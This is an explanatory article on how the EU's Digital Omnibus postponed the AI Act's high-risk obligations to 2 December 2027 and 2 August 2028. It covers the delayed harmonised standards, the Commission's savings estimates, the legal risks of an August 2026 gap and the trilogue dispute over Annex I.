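# When the EU's high-risk AI rules apply: the dates agreed on 7 May 2026

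## What the AI Act regulates and which dates changed

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, amended and adopted it in 2024. Its longest chapter, with 44 of its 113 articles, covers "high-risk" AI, a legal category that includes software for filtering job applications and AI components in surgical robots.

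The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI were to begin in two steps, on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and Council agreed to postpone both, largely because the technical standards companies were to rely on were not ready. Their agreement has since become law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moves the first step to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. A company's deadline depends on how the Act classifies its system.

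### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. Parliament and Council added the ninth through the Digital Omnibus. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and it applies from 2 December 2026.

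Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, the next category, only if the systems meet a long list of requirements. Systems in the category below must meet transparency rules. For example, people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label. The Act leaves all other systems alone, and the Council of the EU gives spam filters and AI-powered games as examples. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this last group makes up an estimated 85% of AI systems. That figure dates from the preparation of the 2021 proposal, before chatbots and image generators came into wide use, so it is at best a rough guide to today's share.

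A system's risk level depends mostly on what it is for. The same language model can be used in a spam filter, which the Act does not regulate, and in a tool that ranks job applicants, which is high-risk. Companies that build the underlying models have their own duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and Council wrote a separate chapter into the law for "general-purpose" models such as OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. That chapter has applied since August 2025.

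### Providers and deployers

Most duties in the Act fall on either providers or deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines both. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. People who use AI privately, outside their work, are not deployers.

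If a software firm sells a program that sorts CVs and a supermarket chain buys it to hire cashiers, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. If the chain builds the program itself and uses it in its own personnel department, the chain is both, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Public authorities and individuals acting professionally can also hold either role.

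"Placing on the market" refers only to the first time anyone makes a system available in the EU, for payment or free. Later sales of the same system count as "making available". The treatment of systems already on sale depends on this distinction.

The AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the EU use the system's output. It does not cover AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, or systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

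### Two routes into the high-risk category

Article 6 of the Act contains two separate definitions of a high-risk system, and each now has its own date.

One definition of high-risk, in Article 6(2), depends on what a system is used for. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. To be high-risk, a system must match one of the listed uses, not just operate in one of the areas. *Annex III*, an online copy of the list kept by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, includes AI that assesses creditworthiness but not AI that detects financial fraud. Under education, it includes software that monitors exams for cheating. A listed system is exempt if its provider shows that it poses no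 significant risk, under conditions set out in Article 6(3). Systems that are high-risk under this definition are called "Annex III systems".

The other definition, in Article 6(1), is based on the product. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets two conditions, and a system must meet both. First, the AI must itself be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or be a safety component of such a product, meaning roughly a part that protects people or property from harm or endangers them if it fails. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. Annex I includes laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. It also includes laws on cars, aircraft and trains, but these are in a separate part, Section B, and the AI Act applies to those products mainly through each sector's own law. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery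 into Section B too. Systems that meet both conditions are "Annex I systems".

### What Chapter III requires

Both kinds of system fall under Chapter III of the Act. It has five sections, and the postponement concerns the first three.

Section 1 (Articles 6 and 7) classifies. It contains the two definitions above and the Commission's powers to amend the list in Annex III.

Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) sets the requirements for the system. The provider of the CV-sorting program would have to run a risk management process for as long as the program is in use, and test the program before sale against metrics set in advance (Article 9). It would have to examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps against any it finds (Article 10). It must prepare technical documentation before the program reaches the market (Article 11), and the program must be able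 to log its operation automatically (Article 12). The buyer must receive instructions that state, among other things, how accurate the program is and in what circumstances it may create risks (Article 13). The people who oversee the program must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar (Article 14). Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

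Section 3 (Articles 16 to 27) sets out the duties of organisations that supply or use high-risk systems. Providers must have a quality management system, keep their documents and logs, correct faulty systems and cooperate with the authorities. Importers and distributors have an article each. Under Article 25, a company that turns someone else's AI into a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider must help with information and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out such a conversion. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system in operation, among other duties, and Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

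The postponement does not cover Sections 4 and 5. Section 4 governs the notified bodies, the independent organisations that test high-risk systems, and has applied since 2 August 2025. Section 5 covers standards, conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements), certificates and registration. It has no new date, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. This changes little in practice, because the rules that make a system high-risk and the requirements it would be assessed against do not apply yet.

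### Entry into force and application

EU laws commonly have two kinds of starting date. A law becomes part of the legal order when it enters into force, but people only have to obey each duty in it from that duty's application date. The gap gives companies and authorities time to prepare.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages, months or years after that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the stages. The definitions, the first eight bans and a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. The transparency rules followed on 2 August 2026, when enforcement also began for everything that already applied. The high-risk rules are the last large block, and the final ones, for Annex I systems, apply from 2 August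 2028, four years and a day after the Act entered into force.

Official pages do not always distinguish between entering into force and beginning to apply. In its FAQ, the European Commission writes that the duties for Annex III systems will "enter into force" on 2 December 2027, but that is the date they begin to apply. The text of these duties is already law, so a company can work from it now.

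### The old dates and the new ones

Article 113 of the Act contains all the application dates. Its original text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 113*, set a general date of 2 August 2026 and three exceptions. None of the exceptions covered Annex III systems, so the general date applied to them. For Annex I systems, one exception set a later date of 2 August 2027 for Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations". The Digital Omnibus replaced that exception with one that covers both groups.

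| Group | Old application date | New application date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems: high-risk because of their use (Article 6(2)) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I systems: high-risk as regulated products or their safety components (Article 6(1)) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The old dates were August 2026 for one group and August 2027 for the other, but people often give August 2026 for both. The Digital Omnibus probably helped to spread this mistake. Recital 40, part of its explanatory preamble, gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for the high-risk duties, followed by both new dates, and never mentions August 2027. However, the same recital later refers to "the difference between the initial dates", and recital 1 gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all the Act's rules would apply. The original Article 113 is decisive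 because the articles of an EU law are binding, while its recitals only explain them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, confirms this by showing the deleted sentence with the 2027 date.

For a maker of medical devices, the mistake makes the postponement look like 24 months instead of 12. It also hides the fact that a company with both kinds of system now has eight months between its first deadline and its second, down from a year under the old calendar.

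The binding wording, in Article 113, third paragraph, point (c), provides that "Chapter III, Sections 1, 2, and 3" will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(2) and Annex III", and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(1) and Annex I". The only exception is Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classification and places no duty on companies.

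These dates are now law, since Parliament and Council have completed the procedure. Articles from May and June 2026 often describe them as a political deal that still needed approval, which was correct at the time. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, for example, records a "provisional agreement" after nine hours of talks on 7 May. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026. The Official Journal (the EU's law gazette) published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would otherwise have begun to apply.

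## Why the dates were moved, and the case against moving them

In recital 40 of the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council give two delays as their reasons for moving the dates. Companies were still waiting for technical standards and official guidance on how to comply, and the national authorities that would supervise them were late as well. They argue that keeping the date of 2 August 2026 under those conditions would have raised costs significantly and put the effectiveness of the rules at risk.

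The delays are well documented. The dispute was over whether they justified postponing the rules by 16 and 12 months, and over who would be harmed by the wait.

### How a standard makes a requirement testable

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It gives no figure, since no single figure could suit both exam-monitoring software and a surgical robot. The firm that sells the CV-sorting program has to decide how to measure accuracy. It could count how often the program agrees with an experienced recruiter, or how many suitable applicants it rejects, and a program may do well on one measure and badly on the other. The firm also has to decide how many CVs to test the program on, whether to report results separately for men and women, and how many mistakes are too many. A supervisory authority could later disagree with any of these choices.

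Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards made at the European Commission's request, can answer such questions in advance. The Commission's *General FAQ* says they translate legal requirements into technical specifications. For accuracy, a standard might specify how to choose a measure that fits the system's purpose, how to assemble the test data and what to record. An engineer can follow such instructions, and an auditor can check whether the engineer did.

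A system built to a harmonised standard is also legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. In its updated request for AI standards, the Commission says this presumption of conformity applies to Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the system itself. An authority that doubted the CV program would then have to show what was wrong with it, and the firm would not have to defend its whole method.

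Companies don't have to use a standard and can show in other ways that they comply. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus proposal, warns that complying without a standard costs considerably more, especially for small companies with few legal resources. In certain cases, using a standard also lets a provider assess its own system instead of paying an outside body.

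If standards are late, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules that serve the same purpose. Recital 40 lists these as late too, so the standards bodies were not solely responsible for the gap.

### Three years without a standard

The task of writing the standards went to CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. Both work through national standards bodies. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, shortly after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

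The Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final text of the Act appeared. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the first deadline was April 2025, which would have left companies about 15 months to prepare for August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed it. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request to match the final Act and extended the deadline to the end of August, which they also missed. When the Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, no standard was ready and less than nine months remained until August 2026.

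The working method explains some of this. According to slides that the Council of the European Union received in 2025, JTC 21 has to build consensus, relies on national bodies for comments that reflect their countries' agreed views, and puts its drafts out for public consultation. It also had to start work before anyone knew what the final law would require.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards with an "exceptional package of measures" (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came about eight months later.

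Sources give different dates for EN 18286 because it passed through several stages. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the two organisations approved it in June 2026 and had published it by 30 July. The presumption of conformity depends on citation in the Official Journal. The Commission cited the standard there through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The European Parliament's timeline gives October 2026 as the publication date, referring to this citation.

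EN 18286 tells a provider how to organise, document and control its development work, chiefly to meet Article 17. It does not give a method for deciding whether a CV-sorting program is accurate enough, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) is generous in saying that "This standard changes everything". Other standards will deal with matters such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. When the European Parliament last updated its timeline on 21 October 2026, a little over 13 months before the new date for Annex III systems, it listed all of these as still under development.

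EN 18286 took about four months to get from approval to the Official Journal. If the other standards take as long, CEN and CENELEC must approve them by about the end of July 2027 for companies to have the presumption of conformity on 2 December. Until they are approved, companies would have only drafts to build to.

Those developing the AI standards are now under pressure to work more openly as well as quickly. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent. Someone who complained to the Ombudsman about AI standards had asked the Commission in May 2025 which organisations the JTC 21 experts belong to, and had requested the agendas and minutes of one of JTC 21's working groups. These requests are reasonable,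 since the experts' choices will largely determine what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice.

The Commission has also proposed to reform European standard-setting as a whole. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported in October that the reform would speed up the process and give smaller companies more influence. The reform will probably come too late to help with the AI standards.

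### The missing authorities

The AI Act leaves much of the supervision of AI systems to the member states. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities and notify the European Commission of its rules on penalties. The Commission's staff paper says that "many" missed the deadline but gives no number. Many governments reported that they were short of money and staff and had to compete with private companies for people who understand AI.

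A country without a "notifying authority" cannot designate the notified bodies that test certain high-risk systems. If no body in the country can carry out a required test, the provider has to wait or pay a body in another member state to do it. According to the staff paper, this is likely to be the most significant cost of setting up the authorities late.

The shortage of notified bodies affects only systems that need outside assessment. Recital 43 of the Digital Omnibus notes that, among the uses in Annex III, these are currently only biometric systems. The shortage is therefore a good reason to give makers of medical devices or face recognition more time, but a poor reason to delay the rules for CV-sorting software, which the provider assesses itself.

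Companies also worried that authorities in different countries and sectors would interpret the same rules differently. In a Commission survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early, 57% expected fragmented supervision to cause them difficulties. More time helps only if governments use it to fix this, and they had already missed one deadline.

### Conditional dates or fixed dates

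The Commission originally proposed the dates that are now law as the latest dates on which the high-risk rules could start to apply. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission formally confirmed that companies had adequate support, and to Annex I systems after 12 months. If the confirmation came late or never, the rules would have applied anyway from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

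If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that support was ready, the rules would have applied from 1 September 2027 for the CV-sorting program and from 1 March 2028 for an AI component in a medical device. Under the law as adopted, the dates are three months later for the first and five months later for the second. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the date for Annex III systems, because the six months would have ended after the latest date allowed. For Annex I systems, the cutoff would have been 2 August 2027.

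Under the proposal, "adequate support" could include common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines as well as standards. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown to the rules applying while JTC 21 was still drafting the standards.

Business groups disagreed about how to set the dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, sets out their positions. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted to tie the dates to the availability of standards and official guidance. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for fixed dates and named the two that later became law. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the rules to start a full year after the standards were in place.

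Parliament and Council dropped the confirmation mechanism and made the two latest possible dates the only ones. The preamble does not defend this choice directly. Recital 40 comes closest, naming legal certainty and the avoidance of further delays as aims and calling on the Commission to have support ready "in due time". Fixed dates do improve legal certainty. Under the proposal, a company with an Annex III system might have learned its deadline only six months ahead, from a decision whose timing nobody outside the Commission could predict. Fixed dates also spare the Commission the lobbying that such a decision would have attracted.

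The drawback of fixed dates is that the rules can no longer start early. Even if all the standards appeared next spring, job applicants and patients would have to wait until the dates in the law for the rules to apply.

Companies gave up less than it may seem. If the standards slip again, the rules will apply without them in December 2027, as they would have under the Commission's proposal, which had the same final deadlines. Only a link to the standards with no final deadline would have protected companies against a long delay, and it could have postponed the rules indefinitely. The demands of SMEunited and the telecoms associations leaned towards such a link. A further extension would now need another amendment to the Act. The preamble sets no date for the standards, though it does set dates for some guidance, including 1 August 2027 for guidelines on Annex I systems and 2 September 2027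 for guidance on monitoring systems after sale.

### What the savings figures measure

The Commission estimated that the whole Digital Omnibus package would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. The delay accounts for only part of these savings. The Commission's staff paper sets out the calculation behind each figure.

| Figure | How the Commission calculated it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
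| About €10,000 per company | Theoretical maximum from the impact assessment for the 2021 proposal | Compliance with the high-risk rules, regardless of the delay |
| €68–204 million a year | 34% of yearly compliance costs (€100–500 million) and verification costs (€100 million) | The delay alone |
| €222.75 million a year | 222,750 companies that use AI, at €1,000 each | The change to the duty on staff knowledge of AI |
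| €297.2–433.2 million a year | Sum of five items, including the two above | The whole package |
| Up to €429.5 million a year, as Niestadt reports | The upper total without €3.7 million for public authorities | The whole package, businesses only |

The delay makes up 23% of the total estimated savings at the lower end and 47% at the upper end. The largest item at both ends is the change to the duty on staff knowledge, but that figure is out of date. The Commission wanted to remove this duty from companies altogether, but Parliament and Council kept a softer version, so companies will save less than the estimate assumes.

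The figure for the delay depends on the estimate that complying without standards would raise companies' costs by 34%. This estimate comes from the same survey of early adopters. A fifth of respondents expected a rise of more than 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, 27% expected 20% to 50%, and the remaining 40% gave no figure. The staff paper does not explain the calculation, but averaging the answers gives 34% if the top group is counted as 80%, the other two groups at their midpoints, and everyone who gave no figure as zero. Leaving out those who gave no figure raises the average to about 57% and the yearly saving to between €113 million and €340 million.

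Neither version is reliable. The survey ran for two weeks in September 2025 and drew 44 responses, almost half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. The shares reported for this question are all multiples of one fifteenth, so either 15 or 30 companies answered it, and nine or 18 of them put a number on the increase. These companies were predicting the cost of rules that did not yet apply to them, and a high estimate strengthened the case for postponement. The Commission then multiplied their average by cost estimates for the 2021 proposal, which Parliament and Council later changed. The staff paper concedes that no reliable calculations of compliance costs exist.

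The estimate also assumes that the rules wait until standards or an equivalent are ready. Fixed dates do not guarantee that, and if the rules applied before then, companies would lose the saving from that day. The calculation leaves out any loss to people the rules would have protected during the delay. The figure suggests that companies expected trouble without standards, but it is of little use for judging whether the delay was worth it.

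### Objections and replies

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay and to other parts of the package. Consumers and workers would have to wait longer for protections that the EU had already promised them. If a CV-sorting program wrongly rejects an applicant in 2027, the applicant can still turn to discrimination and data protection law, but cannot count on the provider having examined its training data for bias, as the AI Act will later require. The delay also means that more systems will be exempt under the rule for existing systems.

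The Commission gave two different answers on the same day about whether the changes would affect fundamental rights. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, it wrote that it did not expect them to alter the Act's effect on those rights, because the scope and content of the rules stayed the same. In the staff paper, it accepted that the postponement could delay the benefits for those rights. It called this proportionate, since the alternative was to apply rules that might be unworkable or extremely costly, which would restrict the freedom to conduct a business. The Commission was more candid in the staff paper, but its argument there depends on how unworkable the rules would have been, and it had little evidence of that beyond the survey and its consultations.

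NGOs and some standards bodies warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Those that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money earlier than they needed to, and others might now conclude that waiting saves money. Businesses replied that without standards, early work could prove wrong and have to be redone. Both points are fair. Fixed dates partly address the NGOs' concern because companies can budget for them, but a legislature that has moved a deadline once will find it harder to convince anyone that the next one is final.

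Another dispute concerned the Commission's decision not to carry out an impact assessment, the formal study that normally accompanies a major proposal. The Commission argued that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing. Niestadt points out that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options. Parliament had also urged the Commission in September 2025 to prepare one for every legislative proposal. Instead, the Commission offered the staff paper, which sets out stakeholders' views and estimates savings.

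The claim that there were no options is hard to accept, because business groups alone proposed three ways of setting the dates, and Parliament and Council chose a different one from the Commission's. The Digital Omnibus could also have postponed fewer duties. The presumption of conformity concerns Articles 9 to 15, but the Omnibus also postponed deployers' duties in Articles 26 and 27, such as assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights. Deployers depend partly on information from providers, so setting separate dates for their duties might have worked badly, but an impact assessment could have examined that.

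Some critics thought the problem lay in the requirements themselves, which more time would not fix. The Commission's own evidence partly supports them. In its survey of early adopters, 75% complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance, while 52.5% mentioned late standards. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized companies, 30% had difficulty working out whether and how the Act applied to them, and only 18% named access to standards, guidance and similar tools. Niestadt also cites research by Luca Holst and colleagues, who found that some of the transparency requirements may affect innovation and asked legislators to define "transparency". On the other side, Niestadt cites Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who see the Act as guardrails that could make companies more confident about using AI.

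The complaints about unclear rules and missing standards overlap, since standards exist largely to make vague requirements precise. In the Commission's public consultation, companies that develop AI cited the lack of standards, guidance and other tools most often, with 62 replies, ahead of uncertainty about the Act's scope, with 52. But a standard for measuring accuracy does not tell a company whether its product is high-risk. That requires a clearer law or better guidelines. Parliament and Council made some changes to clarify the law. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that a part whose only purpose is convenience or better performance does not count as having a safety function. They also moved machinery to its own sector's law, which partly met a March 2026 demand from several business organisations to do the same for all products already under EU safety law.

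Much of the remaining criticism concerned the rest of the package. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, civil society groups and trade unions demanded an end to any attempt to reopen the AI Act. In February 2026 they focused on the plan to stop registering systems that providers themselves had judged not to be high-risk. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor delivered a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. According to Niestadt, they supported the general aim of addressing the Act's practical difficulties, but opposed the registration change and the weaker duty on staff knowledge. They also called for strict limits on the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias.

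Critics had some success with these points. The final law allows the use of such data only where "strictly necessary", rather than "necessary" as the Commission had proposed, and companies must still promote their staff's knowledge of AI. On the timetable, critics won only the certainty of fixed dates, which are the latest the Commission had proposed.

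## Why the law had to be finished before 2 August 2026, and how it was

By the end of March 2026, Parliament and Council had each voted for the same two new dates. The law setting those dates took until 27 July to enter into force because the negotiators disagreed about another question. Until then, the old date for Annex III systems remained law.

### Why a political agreement could not move the date

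The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without national legislation. The duties for Annex III systems would therefore have begun automatically on 2 August 2026. Neither the Commission nor a national government could suspend them. Only another law adopted by Parliament and the Council could change the date, and that law had to be in force before 2 August.

The deal of 7 May therefore had no legal effect by itself. For the new dates to take effect, Parliament and Council had to formally adopt it, and the adopted law then had to appear in the Official Journal and enter into force, all before 2 August. Some law firms described this condition a little loosely. *Provisional Agreement on the AI Omnibus* (Böcker and Strehlau, 2026) mentioned only formal adoption before that date, as did *The Digital AI Omnibus* (Angene, 2026) on 30 June.

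The dispute that held up the law was about Annex I, but only the Annex III date, 2 August 2026, was close. If the talks had dragged on into the autumn, the high-risk rules would already have applied to a firm with a CV-sorting program, which falls under Annex III. The maker of a surgical robot, which falls under Annex I, had another year and would have lost little.

### Eleven days in August

If the Official Journal had published the Digital Omnibus on 10 August, the law would have entered into force on 13 August. The duties for Annex III systems would then have applied for 11 days (eight of them working days), from 2 to 12 August.

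Even then, the duties would have applied to few systems. The original Article 111(2) exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design later changed significantly. A CV-sorting program first sold in July would have been exempt, but the same program first sold on 5 August would have needed technical documentation, a conformity assessment and everything else Chapter III required on the day of sale. An older program would also have had to meet these requirements if its provider significantly changed its design that week.

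A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, could have asked the provider for its documents and ordered it to correct or withdraw the program. Article 79 of the Act gives a company up to 15 working days to obey such an order, nearly twice the gap of eight working days. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but hardly any authority could have investigated and imposed a fine within those eight days in August. Many countries had been late in naming an authority. The more realistic risk was that an authority would open a case during the gap and continue it afterwards.

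National courts must also apply EU regulations as they stand. The AI Act creates no right to damages, but national law can give competitors or customers a claim. In Germany, for example, a competitor that had paid for full compliance might have asked a court to stop sales of a program that broke the rules. After 13 August, the court would have had little reason to grant the request, though the firms could still have argued over losses and legal costs from the days before that date.

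A cautious company would have held back new products and design changes until 13 August. A wait of known length does little harm, but planning would have been much harder if Parliament and Council had still been deadlocked in August, because nobody would have known whether the gap would last weeks or months. After the April talks failed, Conventus Law (2026) published advice by Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird, who told companies to plan for 2 August 2026 and restart any compliance work they had paused.

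### Whether a later law could have excused the breaches

Soon after the Commission published its proposal, CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, raised the possibility that regulators would pursue infringements that a later law might "pardon" retroactively (*EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*). EU law gives companies some arguments for such a pardon, but no certainty of getting one.

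The Digital Omnibus has no retroactive clause for the high-risk dates. In the *Salumi* judgment of 1981, the EU's Court of Justice held that new substantive rules apply to earlier situations only if their wording, purpose or structure clearly shows that they should. A provider that sold its program on 5 August could have pointed to the amended Article 113, which makes the duties apply "from" December 2027, and argued that it had no earlier duty to breach. The authority could have replied, more in line with *Salumi*, that the old Article 113 was the law on 5 August and that the new one did not apply retroactively.

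The provider could also have relied on the rule about milder penalties. Under Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, if the law introduces a lighter penalty after an offence, that penalty applies. The rule concerns criminal penalties, but EU courts treat some administrative fines as criminal if they are severe and meant to punish. In recital 15 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council accept that penalties for breaking the new bans may count as criminal in this sense.

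It is less clear whether a postponement counts as a milder law. *Clergeau* (2018) concerned French defendants accused of making false declarations to obtain export subsidies for meat. The subsidy rules had since changed so that the meat would have been eligible. The Court of Justice held that the defendants could still be convicted, because the change did not reflect a new view of the offence. An authority could have made the same argument about the AI Act, since Parliament and Council had moved the date without deciding that untested recruitment software was harmless. The provider could have answered that the legislators had found the original date unjustified, as recital 40 states.

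A clause making the new dates apply retroactively from 2 August would have put companies in a stronger position. In *Racke* (1979), the Court held that an EU measure cannot normally take effect before its publication. It allowed exceptions where the measure's purpose requires it and people's legitimate expectations are respected. A clause that lifts duties is easier to defend under this test than one that imposes them. Competitors that had complied and job applicants who had counted on the protection could have objected, but the Court would probably have upheld the clause for a gap of 11 days.

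The clause would still have been a poor remedy. Companies could not have relied on it before it was published, so cautious ones would have held back their products anyway. The text that Parliament approved in June also had no such clause. To add one in late July, Parliament and Council would have had to reopen a finished text and vote again, which would have made the gap longer.

### The steps from mandate to law

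Only the Commission can propose a law of this kind, and Parliament and Council must then adopt the same text. To save time, they usually negotiate that text before either takes its formal vote. Each first settles its own negotiating position, or mandate. The vote counts below come from the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, its *Artificial Intelligence Act* and its press release on the June vote.

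| Date in 2026 | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Council agrees its mandate | Council can negotiate |
| 18 March | Two parliamentary committees vote 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions | Parliament has a draft mandate |
| 26 March | Full Parliament votes 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions | Parliament can negotiate |
| 28 April | Talks fail | None |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a provisional deal | None until both institutions approve it |
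| 16 June | Full Parliament votes 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions | Parliament adopts the agreed text |
| 29 June | Council approves Parliament's text | Parliament and Council have adopted the law |
| 8 July | Presidents of Parliament and Council sign | The law is ready for publication |
| 24 July | Official Journal publishes the law | The wait for entry into force begins |
| 27 July | The law enters into force | The new dates replace the old ones |

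The Council settled its position first. Member states' ambassadors endorsed it on 13 March, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026). In Parliament, the committees for the internal market and for civil liberties shared responsibility for the proposal. Each appointed a rapporteur to steer it through Parliament and lead Parliament's negotiations. The internal market committee chose Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and the civil liberties committee chose Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group.

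*Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) compares the two mandates. Both replaced the Commission's conditional dates with the same fixed ones. Both also proposed restoring a simplified registration duty and banning AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. But Parliament's mandate would also have lightened the AI Act's requirements for products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys.

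### Why the talks failed on 28 April

Negotiators for Parliament and Council met on 28 April for the second "trilogue", a closed negotiation in which the Commission also takes part. It was the last scheduled session, according to Casovan (2026) in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. The negotiators gave up after about 12 hours, at around two in the morning.

The dispute was about the two parts of Annex I. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, but apply to those covered by Section B only once the EU has written the requirements into the sector's own rules. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026) reports, citing the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, that Parliament's negotiators wanted to move laws from Section A to Section B.

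After the move, a maker of medical devices would have had to follow one law instead of two. The move would also have affected who could test the device, because a body that assesses medical devices is not automatically qualified to assess compliance with the AI Act. Patients' protection would have depended on when the EU added AI requirements to the medical device rules and how strict those requirements were.

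The EPP pressed hardest for the change. Kokalari said after the talks that the Council had to show it was serious about cutting overlapping rules. Germany's government also supported the change. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, also a Christian Democrat, had promised at the Hanover industrial fair in April to free industrial AI, where possible, from a "regulatory straightjacket" (Reuters, 2026). Siemens, one of Germany's largest industrial companies, demanded an end to "double regulation".

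Most other governments disagreed. Five days before the talks, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI. According to Conventus Law, the Council would discuss only technical adjustments. Casovan writes that the Commission did not support Parliament's exemption either.

Parliament was divided. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the original Act, warned that a complete shift would split it into "twelve separate compliance logics", one for each law then in Section A. McNamara saw the case for reducing overlaps but had said that moving AI rules into sectoral laws could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying". More than 40 civil society organisations had written to Parliament in mid-April opposing the proposed changes, according to The Next Web's *EU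 and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026).

The Greens blamed the EPP for the failure. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), their negotiator Kim van Sparrentak spoke of "a German EPP coup together with the far right". The group also alleged that Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had given the orders, and that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had proposed the two-week pause. These are one side's claims, and Kokalari blamed the Council instead. Van Sparrentak's warning of a "total legal vacuum" was misleading, because if the talks had kept failing, the high-risk rules would have applied in full, with most of the standards and some of the authorities missing.

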